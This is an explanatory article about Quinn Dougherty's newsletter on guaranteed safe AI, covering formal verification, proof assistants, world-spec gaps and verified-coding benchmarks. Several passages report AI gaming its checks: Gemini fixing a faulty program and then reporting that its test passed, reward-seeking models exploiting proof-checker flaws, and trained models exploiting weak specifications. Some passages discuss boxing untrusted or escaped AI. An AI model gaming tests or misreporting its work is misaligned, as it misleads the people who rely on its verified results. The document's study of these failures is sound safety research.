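# Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI, Quinn Dougherty's newsletter

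## What the newsletter was and the research it followed

*Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* was a Substack newsletter by Quinn Dougherty. Dougherty specialises in proof assistants, which are software in which people or AI systems write mathematical proofs that a small trusted program then checks. Dougherty published the newsletter under that name from July 2024 to October 2025, renamed it *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* late that year, and continued it in 2026. It mixed Dougherty's opinions with news from a small field of research into how to give AI systems mathematical safety guarantees.

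### Guaranteed safe AI

The field takes its name from a May 2024 position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The paper used the term "guaranteed safe AI" (GSAI) for a family of research agendas that aim to build AI systems with high-assurance, quantitative safety guarantees. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper grew out of the *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop*, an April 2024 meeting in Berkeley of scientists who had arrived at similar ideas separately. Two of the paper's authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had proposed a strategy called "provably safe AI" the year before. *Provably Safe AI* (2024), a summary of a conversation between Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, places that strategy within the GSAI family.

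In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the guarantee comes from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification, given the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

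For an AI that controls a power grid, the world model would describe how the load on each line responds when the AI opens or closes a switch. The specification might require that no line carries more than its rated load. The verifier would have to show that the AI follows this rule as long as the grid behaves as the model describes. Without the world model, there would be no way to predict which commands would overheat a cable. Without the specification, there would be no rule to check the AI against, and without the verifier, there would be no assurance that the AI follows it.

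Guarantees in this family range widely in strength. Testing gives some evidence of safety but sets no firm limit on the risk. A stronger method puts an upper bound on the probability of harm, and the strongest proves that the system meets its specification. Dougherty (2024), in *July 2024 Welcome Edition*, said that treating guarantees as a matter of degree drew him to GSAI after some years of scepticism about proofs. He added that his career working with proof assistants had biased him towards plans that would use them.

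### Formal verification and proof assistants

Most of the newsletter's coverage concerns the verifier, particularly formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or system meets a stated specification. For example, a programmer can test a sorting program by running it on some lists and checking the results. To verify it, the programmer first writes a specification in a formal logic, stating that the output must be in order and contain exactly the same items as the input. The programmer then has to prove that the program meets this specification for every possible list, including those nobody would think to test.

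If the programmer forgets the second half of that specification, a program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list is in order. The program would be useless even though its proof was valid. Dougherty distinguishes two gaps. A proof of the program closes the spec-implementation gap, which is the difference between what the specification requires and what the program does. It doesn't close the world-spec gap, which is the difference between the specification and what people need or what is true in the world.

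In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), the program, the specification and the proof can all be written in one language. A small core program checks each step of the proof and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof, so an untrusted AI can write it. This is a large part of why people in GSAI became interested in AI systems that prove theorems.

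### What an issue contained

Omohundro suggested the newsletter's name. Goldhaber, who reviewed the first post, contributed the baseball metaphor behind its picture. When the name changed, Dougherty pointed out that the player in the picture was out, not safe. He planned a monthly news roundup with what he called his "biased and wrong takes" and occasional remarks on older papers. In *September 2024 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), he invited suggestions for improvement, but not requests for fewer such takes, which he said were mandatory.

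The welcome issue had most of the newsletter's regular features. Dougherty reported on a talk by Evan Miyazono of Atlas Computing, an organisation that works on tools for writing specifications, and used it to complain that the position papers lacked a roadmap. He thought a good roadmap would be detailed enough to estimate how many people each tactic needs. He also covered a podcast, a job advertisement, a preprint and Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof. He labelled the funding section "jk", for "just kidding", because almost nothing was open to applicants. Later issues advertised postdoctoral posts in Oxford on world models and jobs at the UK's AI Safety Institute, and listed conferences and grant deadlines, sometimes late.

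Dougherty also used the newsletter to recruit for a paper club, which he had proposed in the welcome issue. In *October Paper Club*, Dougherty (2024) asked the field's mailing list subscribers to read a paper on models that prove their own answers correct. For the following month, he chose a paper on a probabilistic form of relational Hoare logic. Hoare logic is a system for proving what a program does. The relational kind compares two programs, or two runs of one program, and the probabilistic form extends this to programs that use randomness.

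Many items got only a paragraph or two, but some of these were quite technical. *November-December 2024 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, for example, discusses the problem that many people and AIs will want to edit a large world model at once. Git, the standard tool for combining programmers' changes, compares files line by line. If one person adds a row to the bottom of a data table while another adds a column at the end, the new column changes every line of the file, so Git reports a conflict across the whole new row. In the table itself, the two changes conflict only in the cell where the new row and column meet.

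David Jaz Myers, a mathematician working on world-modelling in the British research programme Safeguarded AI, proposed defining a difference separately for each type of file. A conflict is a pair of differences that lead from an original file f1 to two versions, f2 and f3. A merge is a second pair, which leads from f2 and f3 to a common file f4. Git's behaviour is roughly the special case in which every file is raw text. Dougherty hoped the same definitions would work for much harder objects than tables, such as probabilistic models of complex systems.

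In the same issue he considered Squiggle, a programming language whose basic objects are probability distributions, as a way to write down beliefs about the world. He worried that most people would not learn a programming language for this, so he welcomed a new AI tool that writes Squiggle from requests in something closer to ordinary English.

### How Dougherty chose what to cover

Dougherty understood GSAI as using AI to help with formal verification, not as verifying the AI itself. In *January-February 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), he summarized this as "AI4FV without being FV4AI", where FV stands for formal verification. He took this view because he expected proofs about the inside of a neural network to require too much computation for anything beyond toy problems.

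Dougherty made exceptions case by case. The welcome issue covered a preprint by Gross and colleagues, who laid the groundwork for proofs that a neural network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Their method borrows from interpretability research, the study of how a network computes its answers. Researchers in that field often use ablation, in which they replace a signal inside the network with an average or random value and see how much worse the result gets. Because a proof has to hold in every case, Gross and colleagues use the worst possible value instead. Dougherty called this a big step forward even though no computer had checked the proofs, and he doubted that rewriting them in Coq would add much. He also warned readers that covering this preprint did not commit him to covering all work that combines formal verification with machine learning.

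The paper for the October 2024 club was a similar exception. Its models answer a question and then try to convince a separate verifier, through a series of exchanges, that the answer is right. Ordinary accuracy figures are averages over many inputs and guarantee nothing about any one of them. Here the verifier's rules ensure that, on every input, no model can get a wrong answer accepted (in proofs of this interactive kind, except with a very small probability). In a modest experiment, the researchers trained a model to compute the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and to prove each result. Dougherty found the approach promising for people who want assurance about the learned model itself, but still far from realistic problems. It is hard to find a firm rule behind these choices, and interest seems to have mattered as much as scope.

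There was too much work in automated mathematics for the newsletter to cover it all. Dougherty said at the outset that he would never be exhaustive and offered a "tasting" instead, partly because he thought the field's links to safety were either tangential or very ambitious. He also sometimes included news of AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm.

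Dougherty was open about his own work. When he covered FVAPPS, a test of AI-written verified programs, he said he was one of its authors, and in the same issue he warned that his colleagues in GSAI would probably disagree with at least one opinion in every edition. His ties to companies were looser and harder for readers to weigh. In *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), he introduced the founders of Theorem, a start-up that works on checking AI-written code, as friends of the newsletter. *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) praises the company again, based partly on demonstrations that the public had not seen. Dougherty disclosed this and said he had considered leaving the item out because Theorem gave so few details, which was fair warning but left readers with nothing to check. He later had his own business in the field, Forall LLC, a small contractor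 for AI and formal methods that shares its web domain with the renamed newsletter.

### From monthly to irregular

The newsletter stayed monthly only through the autumn of 2024. The November-December issue appeared in January 2025 with an apology for the missed month. In the next issue Dougherty said he was done combining two months, but *March-April 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) did so again and opened with another apology. The last issue under the old name covered four months. In it he doubted that he could return to a monthly schedule without help, and asked readers to join him.

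The table lists the eight known issues. They span sixteen months, so the newsletter came out about half as often as promised. There was probably a ninth issue in August 2024, because Dougherty mentioned in September a point that readers "saw last month". The exact dates come from Dougherty's profile on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety. The October topic comes from his announcement on *guaranteed-safe-ai*, the field's mailing list.

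| Issue | Posted | One main item |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | July 2024 | Gross and colleagues' proofs about the accuracy of neural networks |
| September 2024 | September 2024 | The mathematician Terence Tao's comments on a new OpenAI model |
| October 2024 | 28 October 2024 | Probabilistic relational Hoare logic |
| November-December 2024 | 22 January 2025 | FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for AI |
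| January-February 2025 | 28 February 2025 | A reply to Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of GSAI's promises |
| March-April 2025 | 20 April 2025 | An estimate of what it would cost to patch open-source software with AI |
| May-June 2025 | June 2025 | A mathematical result in 3,599 lines of Lean from the company Morph |
| July-October 2025 | October 2025 | The end of a plan for a new AI organisation within Safeguarded AI |

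### Readers and the community around the newsletter

Dougherty wrote for two groups that did not know each other well: people worried about the risks of AI, and specialists in formal methods, the field that includes formal verification. By October 2025, his stated priorities were that people in AI security know what to ask the formal methods community for, and that this community see AI security as its most important customer. He also encouraged readers to forward the newsletter to friends who followed automated mathematics, so that he could slowly "corrupt" them into working on safety. In *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2026), the issue for January to March, he greeted new readers who had found him through aisafety.com, a directory of the AI safety field, and imagined that readers from formal methods sometimes wondered who all these "wackos" were.

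The newsletter's subscriber count is not known. Dougherty cross-posted issues to LessWrong, where the four from October 2024 to March-April 2025 scored 7, 17, 15 and 6 points and drew one comment in total. His 2023 post about mistakes in safety strategies built on formal proof scored 63 points, so he could reach a larger audience on the same forum. The newsletter's scores probably understate its readership, since the posts were links to Substack and subscribers did not need to visit LessWrong.

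The field was small. Its mailing list held 219 conversations by September 2025, including Dougherty's announcements of new issues, invitations to the paper club and notices of a monthly online seminar. The seminar began in early 2024 as "Provable AI Safety Seminars", and Horizon Omega's *Announcing the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars* (2024) explains that the new name better suited a broad field. Each month's session lasted about an hour, with a talk and discussion, and the recording went on YouTube. Lummis, in *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2024 review*, counted about 230 subscribers and 490 registrations for the year. These numbers give an idea of the size of the GSAI community, but the newsletter's circulation could have been well above or below them. The seminars were still running after the newsletter changed its name, and Lummis (2026), in *GSAI Seminar May 2026*, invited the list to a talk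 on formal guarantees for the most advanced AI systems.

Some of the same people met in person at the Guaranteed Safe AI Summit in San Francisco on 8 and 9 March 2025, where the speakers included Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro. Atlas Computing organised the meeting to identify what was holding the field back. Miyazono (2025), in *Atlas Computing updates*, put attendance at about 40 experts from research, industry and philanthropy.

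Readers could pay for the newsletter but got nothing extra for it. Dougherty turned on paid subscriptions to let people signal support and to see whether money changed his motivation to write. He jokingly offered paying readers a share of his "shapley points", a reference to the Shapley value, a game theory formula for dividing credit for joint work.

Readers seem to have valued the newsletter's voice. Dougherty, who signs himself Quinn on LessWrong, wrote in 2026 that about half the reasons people gave him for liking the newsletter came down to his writing the way he talks. He called such a voice a "meat certificate", meaning evidence that a human wrote the text, at a time when anyone can generate a newsletter on current events with AI. People used to tell him that the same verbal tics were bad writing. Some of the newsletter's text was written by AI, however. For *Can We Secure AI With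 Formal Methods?* (2025), the first issue under the new name, he had Google's Gemini model rewrite most of the research abstracts in the style of a chivalric romance. He told readers he had not checked the results for errors, so the papers themselves are a more reliable source for the findings.

In early 2026 Dougherty narrowed the newsletter to uses of formal methods in AI security, because he could no longer keep up with AI and formal methods in general. In *Apr-May 2026 AI Security via Formal Methods* (2026), which carries yet another name, he relayed talk that he was not doing the best possible job. He invited competitors, or a "coup", and offered to help whoever volunteered. He also hoped somebody would start a parallel newsletter on secure program synthesis, the automatic production of software that meets security requirements.

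## What a proof can guarantee, according to the newsletter

Dougherty thought that a proof removes one kind of error from a program, and that people in AI safety often credited it with far more. He had made this argument before the newsletter existed, in a February 2023 post, *Speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment strategy is based on formal proof*, which called formal verification for alignment "the trick that never works". He warned that the gap between the world and the specification does more harm than the gap between the specification and the implementation. He also thought that no specification language with decent tools could express what people care about in an AI, such as whether it deceives them. In the newsletter he kept these warnings but gave proofs a limited role as one protection among several.

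### One layer of Swiss cheese

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs because data has a recursive structure. Every list, for example, is either empty or a shorter list with one item added. To prove that a simple sorting program always works, a programmer shows that it sorts the empty list correctly, and that whenever it sorts a list correctly, it also correctly sorts that list with one more item. Once a proof assistant accepts the proof, attackers cannot exploit a mismatch between the program and its specification.

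An attacker can still exploit whatever the specification leaves out. For example, a sorting program that is proven to meet its specification, and so never returns a wrong list, may still leak information through its running time. Insertion sort, a common method, makes 999 comparisons on a list of 1,000 different items that is already in order, and 499,500 if the list is in reverse. An attacker who times the program could learn something about a secret list without seeing it. This leak is called a side channel, and the proof remains valid because the specification covers only the output. A stricter specification could require the same running time for every list of a given length, but the attacker could measure power use instead.

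For this reason Dougherty treated verification as one layer in a Swiss cheese model of safety. In a 2025 essay on his beliefs about formal methods, he granted that a single verified module might be solid "cheddar", but said the system around it would still have holes. In the February 2025 issue he wrote, "My job is nines, I don't believe in 100%," meaning he worked on getting from 99% to 99.9% and beyond.

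Dougherty saw two main uses for such layers. The first was to verify infrastructure, such as power grids and the SSH software used to log in to remote computers, which would make it harder for an escaped AI to take control. The second was to box an untrusted AI, so that it could affect the world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a specification written by humans. He thought a superintelligence could probably still get out through side channels. But he was betting that AI systems would become far better than people at writing proofs before they became that dangerous, so the box would help for a while. If a superintelligence that could escape came too quickly, he expected the world-spec gap to be "what kills us", even if every GSAI research agenda succeeded.

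### Types and assumptions

In September 2024 Dougherty covered a conference talk called "Types Are Not Safe". A type system checks a program before it runs and rejects mistakes such as adding a number to a name. Lean's types can express an entire specification, and writing a proof amounts to writing a program of the right type. Anyone who equates formal verification with Lean is therefore relying entirely on types.

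Dougherty listed things that nobody had managed to express as a type. A type checker can't check that a user interface works for colour-blind people, or detect that a simulation's starting conditions will send the plane into a hillside. Types can enforce rules about who may open which files, but they can't show which set of permissions makes bribery or phishing easier. AI might remove much of the work of writing richer types. The errors would then be in the specification, and people would have to ask where it came from.

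In the same issue, Dougherty covered a discussion of how to talk about assumptions. David Manheim had posted a worked example of safety guarantees for self-driving cars, and most of the objections concerned assumptions he had left unstated. He then stated more of them, including in the title. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "given", and measuring progress by how far researchers could shrink the assumptions. Dougherty agreed with the sentiment. Another commenter preferred the word "guarantee", because shops guarantee their goods without proving anything.

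Dougherty later objected to that word. Commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2025 post by Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the GSAI position paper, he said that if people accepted the Swiss cheese view, "guaranteed safe AI" was a misnomer. Others in the thread had not understood GSAI as a Swiss cheese approach. He answered that anything short of a panacea is Swiss cheese. By that definition the label fits every safety method, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. He added, more usefully, that what matters is how fast a method can add layers and whether their holes line up.

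### Verifying software or verifying the network

Dougherty's preference for verifying software rather than the neural network itself grew stronger over time. His changing opinion of the preprint on accuracy proofs, which he had covered in the welcome issue, reflects this.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers then tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each network with as little computation as possible, using 102 proof strategies. The table compares three kinds of proof. In the formulas, *v* is the size of the vocabulary (here 64 numbers), *k* is the length of the input (4), and *d* is the width of the network (32).

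| Proof | How the cost grows | Operations needed | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | *v*^(*k*+1) × *k* × *d* | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | *v*³ × *k*² | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | *v*² × *k*² + *v*² × *d* | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. To avoid this, the researchers first worked out how the networks solve the task. A network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to most. The cubic proof uses this knowledge to show that a network handles a mixed input correctly if it correctly handles certain simpler inputs, each with at most three different numbers.

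The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by taking the worst case for different parts of the network separately and adding the results. But the worst cases for different parts may require different inputs, in which case they can't happen together and the proof allows for mistakes that the network never makes. A mathematical trick that reduces this overestimate raised the proved accuracy from 35% to 70%.

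In July 2024 Dougherty called this work "a big leap forward", but by February 2025 he had ruled out verifying large networks because of the cost. Later that year, in the essay on his beliefs, he called the paper approximately a negative result and said it had been the "last shot we had" at verifying neural networks in time.

He described the amount of computation required in two different ways. In February he said that it was sub-cubic in the size of the vocabulary, which matches the paper. In the essay he said that it was barely sub-cubic in the width of the network, which doesn't match, because in the sub-cubic formula above the computation grows only in proportion to the width. The amount the formula gives isn't especially alarming. Ignoring constant factors, a vocabulary of 100,000, a width of 10,000 and an input of 1,000 tokens would take about 10^16 operations, which one modern AI chip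 could do in minutes.

The formula applies only to a single-layer network, though, and to a task that someone has fully reverse-engineered. Gross and colleagues put more weight on another obstacle. When they simplified several parts of the network at once, each simplification introduced a small error. A proof has to assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way, and the resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They could avoid this by doing the full calculation, but that required the computation they were trying to save. They suspected that the problem would get worse with more layers. Dougherty's conclusion about large models is probably right, but this problem is a better reason for it than the cubic growth in computation.

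### The exchange with Zac Hatfield-Dodds

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests Python programs on randomly generated inputs. In a short talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supported formal verification as part of a portfolio but argued that many papers promised too much. The talk made three objections:

- Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can handle.
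- A world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds's example was a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro for DNA synthesis machines, which the talk described as requiring proof that the DNA is safe for humans. That would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.
- Verified software is welcome but doesn't replace work on AI safety. Nor can people stay safe by building only AI tools and no agents, since a simple loop that keeps asking the tool what to do next turns it into an agent.

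Dougherty replied in the February 2025 issue that these were "three sound points which are not cruxes for me". He agreed with the first, which was why he avoided methods that depend on looking inside the network. He said he had been making the second point for years, and he found the DNA proposal "a bit unhinged". He thought the GSAI position paper was less overstated, and he pointed out that much of the Safeguarded AI programme was an attempt to narrow the world-spec gap. On the third, he agreed that it was too late to restrict AI to tools, but he didn't think most GSAI plans depended on that. He also asked how the field could be overrated when most funders were ignoring it.

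Hatfield-Dodds answered that the talk was for academics thinking of moving into AI safety, and that "overrated" referred to proponents' claims, not to funding. Hatfield-Dodds also thought GSAI projects that extended existing practice were much more likely to succeed than those that tried to build a new paradigm, which is close to Dougherty's position. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about whether anyone could narrow the world-spec gap enough to matter.

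### Can anyone close the world-spec gap?

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro claimed that people can model physical, digital and even social systems precisely enough to define guardrails for them. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a sceptical post by Andrew Dickson, Omohundro argued that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary human experience. Engineers have their own models and design rules, which researchers are starting to write in Lean. Omohundro wanted to put a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world, not to verify large neural networks. The gatekeeper would let an action through only if the AI supplied a proof that the action was safe.

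A hardware attack called Rowhammer shows why Omohundro wanted to include physics. An attacker can flip bits in neighbouring rows of a memory chip by repeatedly reading the same row. A proof about a program normally assumes that memory keeps what the program stored, so it doesn't rule out this attack. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro suggested modelling the chip's electromagnetism and materials. Engineers could then identify all dangerous access patterns and translate software into versions that provably avoid them.

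Commenters on Dickson's post doubted that this would scale. One asked how anyone could specify that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in some database server elsewhere on the internet. The specification would have to cover every way a harmless-looking action might damage something else. Another argued that physicists don't derive everyday behaviour, such as how water freezes, from fundamental laws alone. They use measurements to choose approximations that suit a particular situation. This is a serious problem for a proof because it is only as reliable as its weakest approximation.

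Omohundro also corrected Hatfield-Dodds's account of the DNA proposal. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show that the machine can't make anything else. This is much more feasible than having a machine work out which DNA is safe, but it leaves that judgment to the board. If the board approves a dangerous sequence, the machine will make it and the proof will still be valid.

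Dougherty found Omohundro's approach "a little too bottom-up". He softened this view somewhat after a security researcher told him that using physics to eliminate side channels was "merely ambitious".

Ammann defended GSAI without claiming that a model can be exact. She wanted a "sound overapproximation", a model that may be vague but is never wrong. If a machine overheats at 60 degrees and such a model puts its temperature somewhere below 50, engineers can prove that it won't overheat, even though they don't know the exact temperature. The model can also give upper limits on probabilities, such as at most a 1% chance of overheating. In case the model is wrong, a monitor would compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler, trusted controller if they diverge. Having this backup also makes the proof easier, because engineers only need to show that for the next couple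 of steps the trusted controller could still recover, not that the AI will always be safe.

Ammann limited the claim to well-understood areas such as power grids and supply chains. She didn't expect GSAI to produce safe chatbots, and she agreed that proofs about large networks were infeasible.

Hatfield-Dodds replied that GSAI was "vaporware" and that the idea of useful overapproximations was "risible". He wrote that monitoring was an excellent idea, but pointless if people really had a guarantee. This last objection is weak, because the guarantee depends on the world model and the monitor checks whether the model still holds. His complaint about scope is harder to answer, because advocates cite closed, well-understood systems to argue that GSAI is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. Ammann replied to critics that many narrow applications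 could add up to broad protection, but in early 2025 there was no convincing demonstration of even one. A commenter thought "vaporware" was unfair for a field less than a year old.

*Provably Safe AI* proposed designing a mechanical lock and proving that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that no such lock would exist by the end of 2026, and one of the position paper's authors accepted. The author later put their own chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months.

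### Missing specifications

All of this assumes that someone can write the specification. Mike Dodds of Galois, a company that does formal methods work for clients, argues in *Specifications Don't Exist* that nobody can do this for most software. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and the small cores of operating systems are exceptions, because they have clear boundaries and people broadly agree on what they should do. Verifying one is expensive, but researchers know how to do it. For a web browser, there is no precise account of correct behaviour to verify it against.

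Even the PDF format turned out to be too messy to specify properly. Many real PDF files break the official standard. PDF readers try to repair them, each a little differently, because users blame the reader when a file won't open. Galois spent several years on a formal specification that neither described what existing readers do nor settled what they should do. Dodds expects that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and operating system kernel and then get stuck.

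Dougherty accepted much of this, and admitted in a footnote to his 2025 essay that his account of what proofs achieve was therefore overstated. He thought the account could be made to work for pure functions, which only compute an output from an input, as in sorting a list. He expected proofs about side effects, such as sending a message over a network, only in the far future. That timeline is hard to reconcile with his hopes for SSH, which mostly sends and receives messages. It also seems too pessimistic, since researchers have already verified the core of an operating system.

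### Sloppy proofs

In a later essay on the spec-implementation gap, which proofs are supposed to close, Dougherty and Max von Hippel warned that a valid proof may be about the wrong program. When they asked an early version of Google's Gemini to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program, it corrected the program first and then reported that the test had passed. An AI can do the same with a proof by rewriting complicated code into something simpler and verifying that instead, which can miss bugs because they are often in the complicated parts.

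A proof assistant can also accept proofs of false statements. ACL2 lets users mark code as trusted, and the essay includes an ACL2 proof that 1 + 1 = 3. Agda had nine open and 74 closed reports about proofs of a contradiction, from which anything follows. Human colleagues would rarely exploit such a flaw on purpose, but an AI that earns rewards for finished proofs might. One commenter replied that Lean's core had no known holes and that its developers could secure the rest if they made it a priority. The commenter later pointed to Comparator, a new tool for checking Lean proofs from untrusted sources.

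*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* sets out a bet on whether that will be enough. It describes a flawed proof of a seemingly important result that passes Comparator and survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers.

A case from April 2026 is more reassuring. In *Infosec Decoded Season 6 #27*, Bowne and Spindler (2026) discussed lean-zip, a data compression program that AI agents had proved correct in Lean. Someone then used Claude to attack it with unusual inputs and, after 105 million runs, had found two bugs, both in code that the proof did not cover.

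## AI that writes proofs and verified software

Dougherty covered AI mathematics because he considered progress in it a "leading indicator" for progress in automated software engineering, as he wrote in an issue posted in January 2025. He based this on the Curry-Howard correspondence, a result in logic that matches proofs with programs.

### Proofs as programs

Under the correspondence, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a program of that type. For example, a proof of "A and B implies B and A" is a function that takes a proof of "A and B" and returns a proof of "B and A". A proof of "A and B" is a pair, with a proof of A first and a proof of B second, so the function only has to swap the two parts. In Lean, the function is `fun ⟨a, b⟩ => ⟨b, a⟩`. The same code can swap a pair of ordinary data, such as a name and a phone number.

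The essay *proofs as programs* traces the idea to the logician Haskell Curry. By 1958, he had noticed that a clumsy step-by-step style of proof has the same structure as typed programs in combinatory logic, a minimal model of computation. The best-known example is the program that returns its input unchanged, which proves that A implies A.

In July 2024 Dougherty warned readers not to assume that an AI learning to prove theorems is also learning to program, because not every proof is a useful program. Lean's main mathematics library suits classical mathematics, where a proof can show that something exists without producing it. For example, to show that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational, a mathematician can start with √2 to the power √2. If that number is rational, it is the example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which is rational.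 The proof is valid, but it doesn't establish which case holds, so nobody can run it to get the two numbers.

### From AlphaProof to FrontierMath

Dougherty gave this warning when he covered AlphaProof, which combined a language model specialised in Lean with the learning method of the game-playing program AlphaZero. AlphaProof had just reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Dougherty complained that Google DeepMind's announcement didn't explain how the problems got into Lean or how much of the training data was synthetic. He also wanted to know how much of AlphaProof's ability was constructive, meaning it could build the things it proved to exist.

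In September 2024 Dougherty discussed Terence Tao's comments on a new OpenAI model, which Tao thought had improved from an incompetent graduate student to a mediocre one. Tao had also noticed that models often failed in Lean for trivial reasons, such as files that had moved between versions. Dougherty expected that problem to fade. In October 2025 he still called Lean's frequent changes a major pain point, though he said they had been far worse a year or two earlier. In 2024 he couldn't decide whether it was harder for a model to reason well or to turn good reasoning into Lean. As a starting guess, he assumed that a model that could do the work of one mathematics graduate student could also do the work of one programmer of the kind GSAI needs.

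Epoch AI, a research organisation, built the FrontierMath benchmark from hundreds of unpublished problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. Models solved under 2% of them at first, and about a month later OpenAI reported solving 25%. Dougherty objected that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much computation this took, since a model that succeeds on a simple prompt is more impressive than one that needs a compute-intensive search. He was also annoyed that Epoch had disclosed OpenAI's funding of the benchmark only in a later draft of the paper, when the excitement had started to die down. He worried that OpenAI would get a mathematical triumph without any benefit to the safety community.

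FrontierMath no longer separates strong models from weak ones very well. Benjamin Todd (2026) reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had expected 32% by the end of that year.

By October 2025 Dougherty regretted having invoked the Curry-Howard correspondence so loosely. In a short memo he said he had mixed up the strategic case for formal methods with "ways to persuade VCs to fund you". The correspondence is only that a specification can be a statement in a particular logic and that its proof can run as a program. Commercial programmers, though, usually write instructions that change stored values, and verify them with something like Hoare logic. A Hoare-logic proof might show that if x is 3 before the instruction "add 1 to x", it is 4 afterwards, but nobody can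 run the proof in place of the instruction.

He wrote that he had often meant that a model good at Lean proofs would become disproportionately better at software engineering. This claim is much more useful for forecasting, but it is about how models learn, so logic can't settle it.

### FVAPPS

Dougherty and Mehta (2025) had already introduced FVAPPS (Formally Verified Automated Programming Progress Standards) in *Proving the Coding Interview*. This benchmark of 4,715 Lean tasks tests whether models can write and verify ordinary programs. They adapted it from APPS, a collection of Python puzzles like those in job interviews. APPS judges programs by unit tests, each of which checks the program's output for one input.

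The conversion had five stages, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did most of the work:

1. Sonnet put each puzzle's unit tests and one correct solution into a single file.
2. It wrote property-based tests, which state a general rule and check it on many generated inputs.
3. It restated those rules as Lean theorems about every possible input. Each proof was just the word "sorry", which makes Lean accept a statement provisionally. All 4,715 tasks passed this stage.
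4. It translated the Python solutions into Lean and checked them against unit tests, which left 2,089 tasks.
5. A Lean testing tool searched for counterexamples to the theorems. The 1,083 tasks that survived are the curated set.

To solve a task, a model has to write the program and replace every "sorry" with a proof. However, a wrong program can sometimes satisfy the theorems. In one puzzle, a candidate wants to get everyone's vote for as little money as possible. Each voter either sells their vote or gives it for free once enough others have joined. The four theorems to prove are that the cost is never negative, that it never exceeds the sum of all the prices, that it is zero if no voter needs anyone else to go first, and that it is zero in one specific example with a single voter. *CLEVER* (2025), which introduced a competing benchmark, includes a program that satisfies all four by ignoring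 its input and returning zero. Unit tests would catch this, which is presumably why Dougherty later told readers to add them when trying new systems on FVAPPS. He said the unit tests were about the hardest part.

In the first results, Sonnet proved 30% of 406 theorems from about 100 random tasks, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro proved 18%. Many of these proofs were trivial, such as showing that a natural number isn't negative. A person who spent ten hours on the election puzzle finished the program but none of the proofs. Dougherty and Mehta also noticed that Sonnet tended to write programs as loops, which worked but lacked the recursive structure that makes a proof manageable.

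Dougherty was more interested in using FVAPPS to produce training data than in the scores. Every solution that Lean accepts is a checked example, so a developer can train a model on its own accepted solutions and then give it harder tasks. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, tried a similar approach on APPS puzzles translated into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Training raised the models' score from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications, much like the program that always returns zero. With the weak tasks removed and several attempts allowed, training raised the score from 9.7% to 31.1%. Dougherty's idea seems to work, but a model trained this way will find the gaps in a specification before it learns to program well.

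### The Vericoding benchmark

A larger test followed in September 2025. For *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and eleven colleagues, including Dougherty, collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verification tool for the language Rust. "Vericoding" means writing a program and a proof from a formal specification, as opposed to "vibe coding" from a loose description in English. One task is to write a function that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification requires the output to contain only zeros and ones and to equal the sum.

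For most tasks, the researchers gave each of nine ordinary language models five attempts and showed it the error messages after each failure. The headline results were 27% of tasks solved in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. These figures count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, so they overstate what a user could expect from one model.

| Language | Tasks tested | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
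|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |

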